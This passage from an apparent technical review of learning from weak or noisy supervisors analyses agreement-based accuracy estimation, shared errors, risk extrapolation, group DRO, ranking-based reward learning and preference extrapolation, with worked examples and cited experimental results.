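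Li and Cai's formulas for errors and label costs assume squared loss and one linear learning rule for all supervisors, but the shift argument doesn't. The formulas cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network only as a linear approximation, and all of the experiments use synthetic data.

### Recovering accuracy from agreement

Researchers have long estimated supervisors' accuracy from agreement alone. Their results don't contradict the shift argument, because they add an assumption that rules out most shifts. For example, if the correct answers were reversed on the items that A and B both get wrong, the two would never both be wrong. But if their errors were independent and each were 84% accurate, they would both be wrong on about 2.6% of the items. Anyone who assumes independence can therefore reject the reversed answers.

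The usual assumption is *conditional independence*. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) defines it as follows, where $Y$ is the correct answer and $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the labels from two supervisors:

$$\Pr[\lambda_i=a,\ \lambda_j=b\mid Y]=\Pr[\lambda_i=a\mid Y]\,\Pr[\lambda_j=b\mid Y]$$

Given the correct answer, one supervisor's label gives no information about the other's. The paper suggests this may nearly hold for advisers who haven't communicated, or for algorithms with different designs or independent sources of information.

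Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known model of this kind in 1979, for repeated and conflicting responses to medical questions. In such models, as Rodrigues and Pereira explain in *Deep Learning from Crowds* (2018), each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they give each label for each true class. The algorithm guesses the correct labels, uses the guesses to estimate each annotator's matrix, uses the matrices to improve the guesses, and repeats. An annotator who usually disagrees with the others ends up with little influence on the guesses.

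Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, use a method for yes-or-no labels that needs no iteration. They apply it to data programming, a framework that Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016 for building training sets from heuristics and other weak sources. Code yes as 1 and no as −1, and let $a_i=\mathbb E[\lambda_iY]$, which is 1 for a perfect supervisor and 0 for one who guesses. In their model, independent errors imply that $\mathbb E[\lambda_i\lambda_j]=a_ia_j$, so three supervisors give three equations in three unknowns:

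$$|a_1|=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;\mathbb E[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{\mathbb E[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}$$

Suppose the first two supervisors agree on 74% of the items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The averages in the formula are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which gives $a_1=0.8$, or 90% accuracy for the first supervisor. The same method gives 80% and 70% for the other two. The formula does not determine the sign, so we must also assume that the supervisors do better than chance.

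These methods estimate the differences in competence that defeat IRM. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, prove that their estimates for yes-or-no labels converge to the true accuracies when the classifiers are independent.

Some methods add logical constraints, such as the fact that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses such constraints, and its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy on four real datasets. A violated constraint means that at least one label is wrong, so constraints can expose an error even when all the supervisors agree, but they can't expose a shared error that violates none of them.

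### When the errors are not independent

Suppose the three supervisors from the last example, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, also label some new items that they all get wrong. These items make up 10% of the data, and the errors on the rest are still independent. Applying the formula to the new agreement rates gives the following estimates.

| Supervisor | True accuracy | Estimate from agreement | Accuracy if the shared errors were correct |
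|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 90.4% | 91% |
| 2 | 72% | 82.9% | 82% |
| 3 | 63% | 74.0% | 73% |

The estimates are nine to eleven points too high because the method treats items that all the supervisors get wrong as items that they all get right. The estimates nearly match the accuracies that the supervisors would have if their shared errors were correct answers.

A fourth supervisor lets us test the independence assumption, which requires $\mathbb E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\,\mathbb E[\lambda_3\lambda_4]$ to equal $\mathbb E[\lambda_1\lambda_3]\,\mathbb E[\lambda_2\lambda_4]$. If the fourth is right on 60% of the ordinary items and is fooled by the same 10%, these products are 0.092 and 0.081, so the test detects a dependence. But it can't determine the cause, because a batch of items that everyone gets right would produce the same labels.

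Dependence between only some of the supervisors can be even more misleading. If supervisors 2 and 3 are copies of one model with 70% accuracy, and supervisor 1 is independent with 90% accuracy, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and only 66% for supervisor 1.

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that dependence of this kind leaves a bias that more unlabelled data cannot remove. They reduce it by estimating each supervisor's accuracy from every possible pair of other supervisors and taking the median. This works in their model if there are more than five supervisors and each depends on at most one other, because most estimates then avoid the dependent pairs. They also note that a supervisor's accuracy can be recovered only if there are two others such that the errors of all three are mutually independent. If every supervisor shares an error, no such pair exists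 for any of them, so none of their accuracies can be recovered.

They tested the correction on film reviews, using simple heuristics that voted based on positive or negative words. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, the standard method had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 64.81, and the median correction raised it to 68.12. Estimating the heuristics' accuracies from correct labels for the same reviews gave 71.79. Using only 120 labelled reviews gave 68.92, slightly better than the corrected method with 40,000 unlabelled ones. This supports Li and Cai's conclusion that a few clean labels help a lot when they are used only to determine how much to trust each source.

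Other methods model the dependence explicitly. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) sorts classifiers into groups, each with a hidden variable between the truth and the group's labels. For example, the members of a group might all rely on the same faulty summary of a document. With several groups, this can prevent a large group of similar classifiers from outvoting the rest. But the paper notes that the model is not identifiable in general, since a single group whose hidden variable equals the truth is just Dawid and Skene's model. So the labels alone can't distinguish a panel that follows the truth from one that follows a common misperception. The paper states that this doesn't affect its algorithms, which look for groups of strongly dependent classifiers.

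### Learning the truth and the annotators' errors together

More recent methods train a neural network on the raw labels and estimate the annotators' errors at the same time. Rodrigues and Pereira add a "crowd layer" to an ordinary classifier, in which a separate matrix for each annotator converts the classifier's output into a prediction of that annotator's label. After training, they remove the matrices and keep the classifier, hoping its output is the true label. They acknowledge that identifiability is an obvious concern, because a wrong classifier combined with suitable matrices can fit the labels equally well. In practice, they start each matrix at the identity, which initially treats every annotator as correct.

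Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels*, prove that a closely related method can recover both the true classifier and the confusion matrices, with bounded error. Their result does not require conditional independence, so two annotators may tend to err on the same items, because the training loss compares the network's predictions with each annotator's labels separately. The proof does require that each class has an annotator who recognises it almost perfectly, that some items belong to each class almost beyond doubt, and that each annotator's errors depend only on an item's true class.

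This last condition excludes the shared errors that matter most here. It holds if annotators accept 20% of wrong answers at random, even if they all accept the same ones, because the network can't predict which ones from the input. But it fails if annotators accept wrong answers that sound confident. If they all did this equally, a network that learned their consensus would fit the labels perfectly, with matrices that showed no errors for any annotator.

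*Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) drops this condition and lets each annotator's errors depend on the item. The method first models the errors of all the annotators together, then adjusts the model to each individual, assuming that what confuses one annotator is likely to confuse similar ones. This requires some items with trustworthy labels. Without clean data, the method selects items where the estimated probability of one label exceeds a threshold. The selection has a theoretical guarantee under limits on the noise. But an item that nearly every annotator mislabels in the same way would also pass the threshold, and the method would then treat the shared error as the correct label.

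## Whether the student can go beyond the best supervisor

Without clean labels, the student can't correct an error that all the supervisors share, but it might still outdo every supervisor on the errors that differ between them. Li and Cai point out that a student can beat the combined labels it trains on without beating the best single supervisor, and can beat the best supervisor without matching a student trained on clean labels. Beating the best supervisor is a demanding test for the methods here, because a developer who knew which supervisor was best could use that one.

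### Mixtures with negative weights

Risk extrapolation, unlike group DRO, also covers mixtures in which some supervisors have negative weights. A student's risk on such a mixture is still the weighted average of its risks on each supervisor's labels, although the mixture may no longer be a possible dataset. Suppose supervisor A answers "yes" to a question and supervisor B answers "no". With a weight of 1.5 on B and −0.5 on A, the answer is "no" with probability 1.5 and "yes" with probability −0.5. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* calls such a mixture a "quasiprobability distribution". The paper allows negative weights because conditions after training may change in the same directions as they vary between training environments, but further.

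The V-REx paper's experiments date from 2020, and none used supervisors who label differently. The researchers tested simulated robot control as well as the coloured digits. They added noise to the robot's observations and also gave the agent noise-free copies of some of the same quantities. They multiplied the copies by 1 and 2 in the two training environments and by 3 in the test, so an agent that relied on them would go wrong. V-REx did better than both IRM and pooled training on two such tasks, with settings tuned on a third.

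V-REx scored within one percentage point of pooled training on each of four standard image benchmarks, with settings chosen without the test data. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, V-REx scored 85.8% and pooled training scored 85.7%. V-REx did poorly on simulated data where the amount of label noise differed between environments.

Timing also mattered. On the coloured digits, the penalty worked best when the researchers strengthened it after about 100 passes through the data. If they did this too early, the network learned to give a constant answer. By the time they did it in the late runs, the network had already begun to memorize the training set, and memorization alone drove both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties close to zero.

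### Where each method's solution lies

When all supervisors score the same inputs, it is possible to work out where each method ends up. The derivation is new here and assumes squared loss and a student that can represent any function. Treat each supervisor's complete set of scores as a point $y_e$, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between the scores. The student $f$ is also a point, and its risk on supervisor $e$ is $\lVert f-y_e\rVert^2$. For any weights $w_e$ that sum to 1, including negative ones, expanding the squares gives

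$$\sum_e w_e\lVert f-y_e\rVert^2=\Big\lVert f-\sum_e w_e\,y_e\Big\rVert^2+\text{a constant}$$

where the constant does not depend on $f$. A mixture of supervisors therefore has the same effect on training as one supervisor who gives the weighted combination of their scores. The solutions are as follows:

- Pooled training with equal weights gives the centroid, the plain average of the supervisors' scores.
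- Group DRO minimizes the largest distance, so it gives the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the supervisors. This point is always an ordinary average with nonnegative weights, which means that it lies in the supervisors' *convex hull*.
- V-REx with a very strong penalty gives the nearest point that is equally far from all the supervisors. Such a point exists if no supervisor's scores are a weighted combination of the others' with weights that sum to 1. It may lie outside the convex hull.

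The V-REx solution is also a weighted combination of the supervisors, because moving the student away from such a combination, at right angles to all the supervisors' disagreements, adds the same amount to every risk. This raises the total risk without changing the variance.

With two supervisors, all three solutions are the midpoint of the supervisors' scores. In the earlier example, those scores are $a+0.5b+c$ and $a+1.5b+c$, where $a$ is correctness, $b$ is length and $c$ is a confident tone. Their midpoint is the pooled student, $a+b+c$, which has a larger error than the better supervisor (2 against 1.25).

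MM-REx, the minimax form of risk extrapolation, also gives the midpoint, despite its negative weights. With weights down to −0.5, the hypothetical supervisors range from $a+c$, who ignores length, to $a+2b+c$, who favours it more than either real supervisor does. The method protects against both extremes, so it ends up halfway between them. The earlier argument that a hypothetical supervisor with a stronger length bias would discourage the student from using length leaves out the supervisor at the other extreme.

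IRM does move beyond the better supervisor here, to $a+c$, which is an improvement only if length is irrelevant to quality.

### Three supervisors

With three supervisors, V-REx can leave the convex hull, either towards the truth or away from it. Suppose every supervisor scores correctness accurately, but the first adds a length bias of 1, the second adds a bias of 1 towards formal language, and the third has some of each. The table compares two possible third supervisors, with very strong penalties for V-REx and IRM.

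| Third supervisor's biases (length, formality) | Supervisors' errors | Pooled training | Group DRO | V-REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 1, 1 and 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 1, 1 and 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, the supervisors are equally accurate, so the truth is equally far from all of them and V-REx recovers it. Pooled training and group DRO also beat every supervisor, because averaging partly cancels the biases. In the second row, the third supervisor is much better than the other two, and V-REx does worse than all three. It gives the best supervisor a weight of −2.5, but removing both biases requires +2.5. So an improvement in one supervisor can raise the student's error from 0 to 2. The effect is milder with a finite penalty. With a penalty weight of $\beta=100$, V-REx has an error of about 0.06 in the first row and 1.4 in the second.

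An error shared by all the supervisors would remain in every cell of this table, because the weights in all four solutions sum to 1. For example, if each supervisor also favoured confident answers with a weight of 1, every error in the table would rise by exactly 1.

For yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and −1, strong V-REx and IRM choose the same student under squared loss. Every set of labels is then equally far from zero, so the risks are equal only if the student is uncorrelated with the supervisors' disagreements. IRM imposes the same condition. This student stays in the convex hull when there are two or three supervisors but can leave it when there are four, and leaving does not always improve the student.

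For example, suppose three supervisors are each right 80% of the time with independent errors, and a fourth always gives their majority answer, which makes it right 89.6% of the time. The penalty leads to weights of 0.5 on each of the first three and −0.5 on the fourth. The student then gives the unanimous answer when the three agree and outputs zero when they split, which happens on 48% of the items. The fourth supervisor is right on 80% of those items. Pooled training would follow the majority on every item and match the fourth supervisor's accuracy.

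### What a ranking adds

In the two-supervisor example, weights of 1.5 on the first supervisor and −0.5 on the second remove length, but the scores alone give no reason to prefer these weights to the reverse. Choosing them requires knowing that length is irrelevant, or at least that the first supervisor is better than the second.

A ranking is weaker than it may seem. If the student goes a distance $t$ past the better supervisor, it learns

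$$(1+t)(a+0.5b+c)-t(a+1.5b+c)=a+(0.5-t)b+c$$

with an error of $1+(0.5-t)^2$. This beats the better supervisor for any $t$ between 0 and 1, but at $t=2$ the error is 3.25. The ranking suggests a direction and leaves the distance open.

Even the direction of extrapolation can be wrong. Knowing which supervisor is better guarantees only that a small step from the midpoint towards that supervisor will help. According to Li and Cai, adding a second supervisor with a positive weight helps exactly when the average product of the two supervisors' errors is smaller than the first one's mean squared error (counting only errors the student can learn). Extrapolation helps when this average is larger than the better supervisor's mean squared error, where the worse supervisor exaggerates the better one's mistakes. For the earlier scores $a+b_1$ and $a+2b_2$, whose biases are unrelated, weights of 1.5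 and −0.5 give an error of 3.25, compared with 1 for the better supervisor.

### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Several experiments have used rankings to go beyond weak examples. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, started from 12 poor demonstrations of a video game, ranked from worst to best. They trained a network to assign a reward to each moment of play so that higher-ranked demonstrations would have higher total rewards. If $J_i$ and $J_j$ are the predicted totals for two demonstrations, the probability that $j$ ranks above $i$ is

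$$\frac{e^{J_j}}{e^{J_i}+e^{J_j}}$$

They then trained a new agent from scratch to maximize the learned reward. The demonstrations came from an agent at successive stages of its training, and the network was not given the game's score.

The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In a second experiment, six crowd workers compared each pair of demonstrations, and their most common choice served as the ranking. The table shows six of the games, with the best of three training runs for each.

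| Game | Best demonstration | Agent trained on the true ranking | Agent trained on the workers' ranking | Accuracy of the workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |

These are large gains over the demonstrations, which an imitator could at best have copied. Extrapolation was also erratic, as seen in the scores for Hero. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side won decisively. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the agent still found a repeatable way to score points that was absent from the demonstrations.

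Brown and colleagues also ranked the demonstrations by the order in which the learning agent had produced them. This worked about as well as the true ranking on most versions of three simulated walking tasks. A developer might similarly rank supervisors by size or experience without checking their labels.

If every demonstration contains the same fault to the same degree, the ranking provides no evidence about it. The learned reward might then penalize the fault, ignore it or encourage it, depending on how the network generalizes. An imitator would copy the fault, so learning from a ranking at least offers some chance of avoiding it. But an error in the ranking, such as a common belief among the workers that longer games are better, becomes part of the reward, and the agent pursues it further than any demonstrator did.

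### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, extrapolated a model's parameters directly. They took a chat model before training on human or AI preferences, with parameters $\theta_0$, and the same model afterwards, with parameters $\theta_1$. Without further training, they moved further along the same line:

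$$\theta_2=\theta_1+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

The ranking here is the assumption that preference training improved the model. This ranking doesn't determine the distance $\alpha$, so the method used a separate reward model to select it from values between 0.1 and 0.5.

All twelve public models that Zheng and colleagues tried improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. After a correction for answer length, the largest gain was 4.5 percentage points. In a controlled test, extrapolation raised the corrected win rate of a model trained on 20% of the preference data from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% reached by training on the full dataset without extrapolation. But the uncorrected win rate rose by 14.2 points and the corrected one by only 8.4, which suggests that a good part of the apparent improvement came from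 longer answers. Zheng and colleagues warn that the method amplifies spurious features the model learned in training.

A fault equally present in both versions cancels out of $\theta_1-\theta_0$, at least to a first approximation, so the method does not change it. A bias in the preference labels is more dangerous, because $\theta_1$ has more of it than $\theta_0$ and $\theta_2$ will have more still. In the controlled test, GPT-4 both wrote the preference labels and judged the results, so any bias it showed in both roles would count as an improvement.

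### Preference tuning on two weak models

The closest match to weak supervision is *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). They had two weak language models answer the same prompts, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a stronger model to prefer the answers from the better of the two. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between two weak answers can improve a student that would get worse by imitating either.

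The first test of this used something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. The student initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings over another with 3 | 6.1 |

The student learned the direction of the difference between the paired examples, but the pairs didn't show where to stop. It went far past both examples, until nearly every word was a heading.

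In the main experiment, the student was an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. The preferred answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 57.5, and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 45.8. The larger model's answer always counted as the better one, and no one checked the individual answers. Training on these pairs raised the student's score to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for a dataset built with much larger models and GPT-4o's judgements. AlpacaEval 2.0 accounts for about a third of the gain, but on the other ten benchmarks both datasets still improved the average by about 4.3 points.

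The preferred model need not be as good as the student. Training the student to prefer the 1.5-billion model's answers to those of a 0.5-billion model still raised its score to 59.3. An 8-billion model gained less, from 63.9 to 64.3, when it learned to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion model in the same family. Reversing the preference lowered the score to 63.2, which is some evidence that the order matters. But preferring a 72-billion model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion model made the student worse, even though the ranking was correct. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training lowered the probability of good answers along with the rejected ones.

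They also analyse a simple linear classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher align with the truth, where 1 is perfect. Scale all three classifiers to length 1, and let $s$ be the part of the student at right angles to the truth and $d$ the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. In enough dimensions, and with suitable training settings, the student very probably improves if

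$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle s,d\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing mistakes.

A bias of equal strength in both scaled teachers therefore cancels out of $d$. The student does not learn this bias, but would learn it in full from pooled training on the same teachers. However, $d$ would not correct the bias if the student already has it, and models trained on similar text may well have it.

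A bias that is stronger in the better teacher remains a problem. If the student is about 80% accurate ($\alpha_0=0.8$) and the teachers about 67% and 63% ($\alpha_c=0.5$ and $\alpha_r=0.4$), the condition fails once the better teacher leans towards the student's mistakes by 0.075 more than the worse one does. For a student with $\alpha_0=0.95$, it fails at about 0.033. If more capable teachers are also more persuasive when wrong, a correct ranking would push the student towards persuasiveness as well as accuracy.

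## Group DRO and variance penalties when some supervisors are noisier

The comparison of the methods' solutions assumed a student that could reproduce a supervisor's scores exactly. Real supervisors also make random errors that no student could predict from the input, such as when a person clicks the wrong button or a language model happens to sample a bad answer. These errors add a fixed amount, called the *noise floor*, to a supervisor's risk whatever the student learns. With enough data, noise floors don't affect pooled training, because adding a constant to the average loss doesn't change which student minimizes it. But group DRO and V-REx compare the supervisors' risks with each other, so a difference between noise floors can change the result.

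### A calculation with two supervisors

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the predictable parts of two supervisors' scores on the same inputs, and let $D$ be the mean squared difference between them. Each supervisor adds random noise, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. A student that lies a fraction $t$ of the way from $g_1$ to $g_2$ has risks

$$R_1=Dt^2+\sigma_1^2,\qquad R_2=D(1-t)^2+\sigma_2^2$$

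and these are equal when

$$t=\frac12+\frac{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}{2D}$$

Suppose $D=1$, the first supervisor has no noise and the second has noise of variance 1. Pooled training gives $t=1/2$. The two risks are equal at $t=1$, so V-REx with a very strong penalty goes there and copies the second supervisor. Group DRO also goes to $t=1$, because the second risk is larger than the first for all $t<1$ and keeps falling until $t=1$. With a finite penalty weight $\beta$, V-REx gives $t=(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)$, which is 0.67 for $\beta=1$ and 0.92 for $\beta=10$. If the noise variance rises to 3, group DRO stays at $t=1$, but V-REx with a very strong penalty goes past the noisy supervisor to $t=2$. Subtracting each supervisor's noise floor from its risk returns both methods to $t=1/2$.

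The harm depends on the supervisors' predictable errors. If these are unrelated and each has a mean square of 0.5, the pooled student has an error of 0.25 and a copy of the noisy supervisor has an error of 0.5. If the first supervisor makes no errors and the noisy supervisor's predictable errors have a mean square of 1, the pooled student still has an error of 0.25, but the copy has an error of 1.

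Adding supervisors doesn't necessarily help. Group DRO trains the model to match one supervisor's predictable scores exactly whenever that supervisor's noise variance exceeds every other supervisor's by at least the squared distance between the two supervisors' predictable scores. One noisy supervisor can therefore override nine more reliable ones. Statisticians, by contrast, usually give noisier measurements less weight.

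Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version of the result for group DRO. For squared loss, the robust model is a weighted average of the sources' predictable parts, and the weights shift towards the noisier sources. (Their formula for two sources lacks the factor of 2 in the denominator above, but their general result implies it.)

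With yes-or-no labels, noise also affects the student's confidence. The table covers a student that knows every correct answer and is trained on labels from the earlier supervisors who are right 90% and 70% of the time. It shows how much confidence each method gives to the correct answers, next to the results for numerical scores.

| Method | Numerical scores: position $t$ | Yes-or-no labels: confidence |
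|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.5 | 80% |
| Group DRO | 1 | 70% |
| V-REx, very strong penalty | 1 | 50% |
| Group DRO or strong V-REx, noise floors subtracted | 0.5 | 81% |

Group DRO gives the student the confidence that best fits the less reliable supervisor. A strong V-REx penalty makes the student useless, as IRMv1 does in the same case. However, when supervisors give numerical scores on shared inputs, unbiased random noise doesn't affect IRMv1, because its condition depends on the labels only through their average product with the student's output, and noise unrelated to the input averages out.

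### Experiments with one noisy group

*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) tested group DRO on a small problem with unequal noise. Each example had two random features, and the correct label was 1 if their sum was positive. The three groups had 450, 450 and 100 examples, and the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in the first group. The linear classifier was too simple to memorize the flipped labels, so the first group's loss stayed highest and group DRO ended up training only on that group.

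They compared group DRO with their own method, common gradient descent (CGD), which favours the group whose training step most reduces the average loss over all groups. On test data, the worst group's loss was 0.35 with group DRO and 0.25 with CGD. The variance of the solutions between runs was also higher with group DRO, at 1.88 compared with 0.32. In a similar test with handwritten digits and a deep network, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% for group DRO and 88.8% for CGD.

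All three groups followed the same correct rule, so with unlimited data even the noisy group would have led to the right classifier. The loss of accuracy came from neglecting 550 clean examples in favour of 450 noisy ones. If the supervisors also had different biases, the problem in the calculation above would arise too, and more data wouldn't solve it.

Another of their experiments gave each group a different labelling rule, as different supervisors might, by rotating the boundary between the two labels by 30 degrees from one group to the next. The three groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples. Group DRO divided its weight equally between the two outer groups, one of which had only two examples. CGD trained mostly on the middle group and had a worst-group loss of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for group DRO. This suggests that, under group DRO, a supervisor who labels very few items can have the same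 outsized influence as one who labels carelessly. CGD avoids this by favouring supervisors whose labels help to fit the others' labels, so it would probably also favour an error that most of them share.

### Noise in the inputs

Jin and colleagues studied noise in the inputs instead of the labels. They added random noise to both features of the two-bit problem, which represent a digit's shape and colour. The noise had mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in one training environment, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the other. They report that IRMv1 and V-REx with very strong penalties then select the student that always outputs zero, which has a loss of 0.50. Their own correlation penalty, ICorr, gives a loss of 0.18.

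The result for ICorr is easy to confirm. Input noise unrelated to the label doesn't change the correlation between the student's output and the label, so the penalty still forces the weight on colour to zero, and the best remaining weight on shape is about 0.77. The collapse of the other two methods doesn't follow from the algebra. Requiring equal risks gives only one equation for two weights, so many students with nonzero weights satisfy it. The best of them has weights of about 0.71 on shape and 0.18 on colour, and a loss of about 0.17 in both training environments. IRMv1 also has nonzero solutions, and the one with the lowest training loss gives colour slightly more weight than shape (0.46 versus 0.42). Jin and colleagues mention numerical problems with V-REx at extreme penalties, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

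Both penalties still fail when some supervisors are noisier than others. On noise-free test data where colour usually predicts the wrong label, these V-REx and IRMv1 students have losses of about 0.27 and 0.61, compared with 0.18 for ICorr. The IRMv1 student would have a lower loss if it always predicted zero.

Jin and colleagues also added noise to the images in one of the two training environments of Colored MNIST. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 runs on test images without noise.

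| Method | No noise in training | Noise of variance 0.5 in one environment | Noise of variance 1 in one environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 27.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 36.9% | 31.2% |
| V-REx | 69.0% | 43.2% | 33.0% |
| ICorr | 68.3% | 53.7% | 44.2% |

ICorr did better than the others in the noisy cases, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. At the lower noise level, accuracy across its 100 runs ranged from 26.7% to 69.4%, so a developer would need some way to recognize a good run.

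Weak supervisors introduce this kind of noise only if they label different inputs, such as sharp scans for one doctor and blurred scans for another. Giving them all the same inputs removes that difference, but they may still differ in how carefully they label, which can lead ICorr to penalize a truthful student.

### Noise that is equal everywhere

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that IRM and V-REx are unusually robust to label noise. But they flipped labels at the same rate in every environment and focused on large models that can memorize wrong labels.

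Their theory explains why noise makes pooled training rely more on spurious features. Suppose a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, gives the correct label for a share $\gamma$ of $n$ training examples. A model that follows the shortcut must memorize the $n(1-\gamma)$ exceptions. Now flip a share $\eta$ of all labels. Some exceptions then happen to fit the shortcut, while the model that follows the truth has to memorize them. The shortcut therefore requires only

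$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

more memorized examples than the truth does. With 1,000 examples and a shortcut that works for 99% of them, the difference is 10 examples without noise and 5 with 25% of labels flipped. If the shortcut is easier to learn, this small saving may not be enough to make the truth the simpler solution. Collecting more data helps because the difference grows with $n$.

IRM and V-REx directly resist label memorization. Qiao and Low show that a strong IRMv1 penalty can reverse an example's training gradient as the student becomes more confident about it, which pushes the confidence back down. Group DRO can slow memorization early in training, but it has no such mechanism, and memorizing every label still lowers the largest group loss.

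The results on Colored MNIST matched this account. Pooled training was competitive with almost no added noise, but IRM and V-REx did much better as the noise increased. Group DRO was slightly behind IRM and V-REx after 5,000 training steps. When Qiao and Low extended training to 20,000 steps with 25% of labels flipped, group DRO memorized the wrong labels, as pooled training did, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties largely avoided memorizing them.

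The advantage mostly disappeared on photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where each combination of bird and background was a separate environment, and on two modified datasets, Waterbirds+ and CelebA+. Each modified dataset has two environments that both contain every group, but one has twice as many minority examples as the other.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% noise | Waterbirds+, 10% noise | CelebA+, 10% noise |
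|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 86.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 84.9% | 61.9% | 65.6% | 61.7% |
| IRM | 87.0% | 58.8% | 63.3% | 62.4% |
| V-REx | 87.4% | 59.2% | 66.6% | 69.9% |

Noise lowered every method's accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 20 points, and neither invariance method did better than pooled training. Qiao and Low's version of pooled training gives each environment equal weight, so it also benefits from the group labels. V-REx came first on both modified datasets, which resemble a panel of supervisors more closely because every environment contains all the groups. It beat pooled training by 2.0 points on one and 4.5 on the other, with standard errors of up to 2 points. Qiao and Low selected settings with validation data from the test distribution, which would be hard to obtain with only weak supervisors.

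They suggest three reasons why robustness to noise helped so little. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time for memorization. In real photographs, the shortcut may not be much easier to learn than the truth. The strength of the spurious correlation also differed by less than two percentage points between the environments of the modified datasets, compared with ten in Colored MNIST.

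### Why equal and unequal noise have different effects

These experiments are consistent once we separate the amount of noise from its differences between environments. If each label flips with probability $\eta$, a student that disagrees with a share $r$ of the original labels disagrees with a share

$$\eta+(1-2\eta)\,r$$

of the noisy ones. When $\eta$ is the same for all supervisors, the one whom the student fits worst stays the same and equal error rates stay equal. The differences between error rates shrink by a factor of $1-2\eta$, and their variance shrinks by the square of that factor. With 25% of labels flipped, the variance falls to a quarter of its original value while the differences in average error fall to half, so V-REx needs a penalty about twice as strong to have the same effect. This is inconvenient, but it doesn't change what the method looks for.

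When $\eta$ differs between supervisors, so does the first term. Two supervisors then have different risks even if the student fits their original labels equally well, and group DRO and V-REx treat this difference as a failure to fit the noisier one. This happens in Piratla and colleagues' first experiment, and it is consistent with V-REx's poor results, mentioned earlier, on simulated data with varying label noise.

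Supervisors that differ in size, skill or patience will rarely have the same noise rate, so robustness to uniform noise is weak evidence that these methods will work on a real panel.

### Subtracting the noise floor

One remedy is to measure how much worse the student fits each supervisor than it could. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this excess risk the *regret* and minimize its largest value:

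$$\min_f\max_e\Big[R_e(f)-\min_{f'}R_e(f')\Big]$$

The second term is the lowest risk that any student of the same kind could achieve on supervisor $e$'s labels, and it includes the noise floor. In their example, one source always gives 0.1 and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

| Prediction | Risk on the constant source | Risk on the noisy source | Largest regret |
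|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest risk selects 0.6, which improves the fit to the noisy source by 0.03 and worsens the fit to the other source by 0.21. Minimizing the largest regret selects 0.3.

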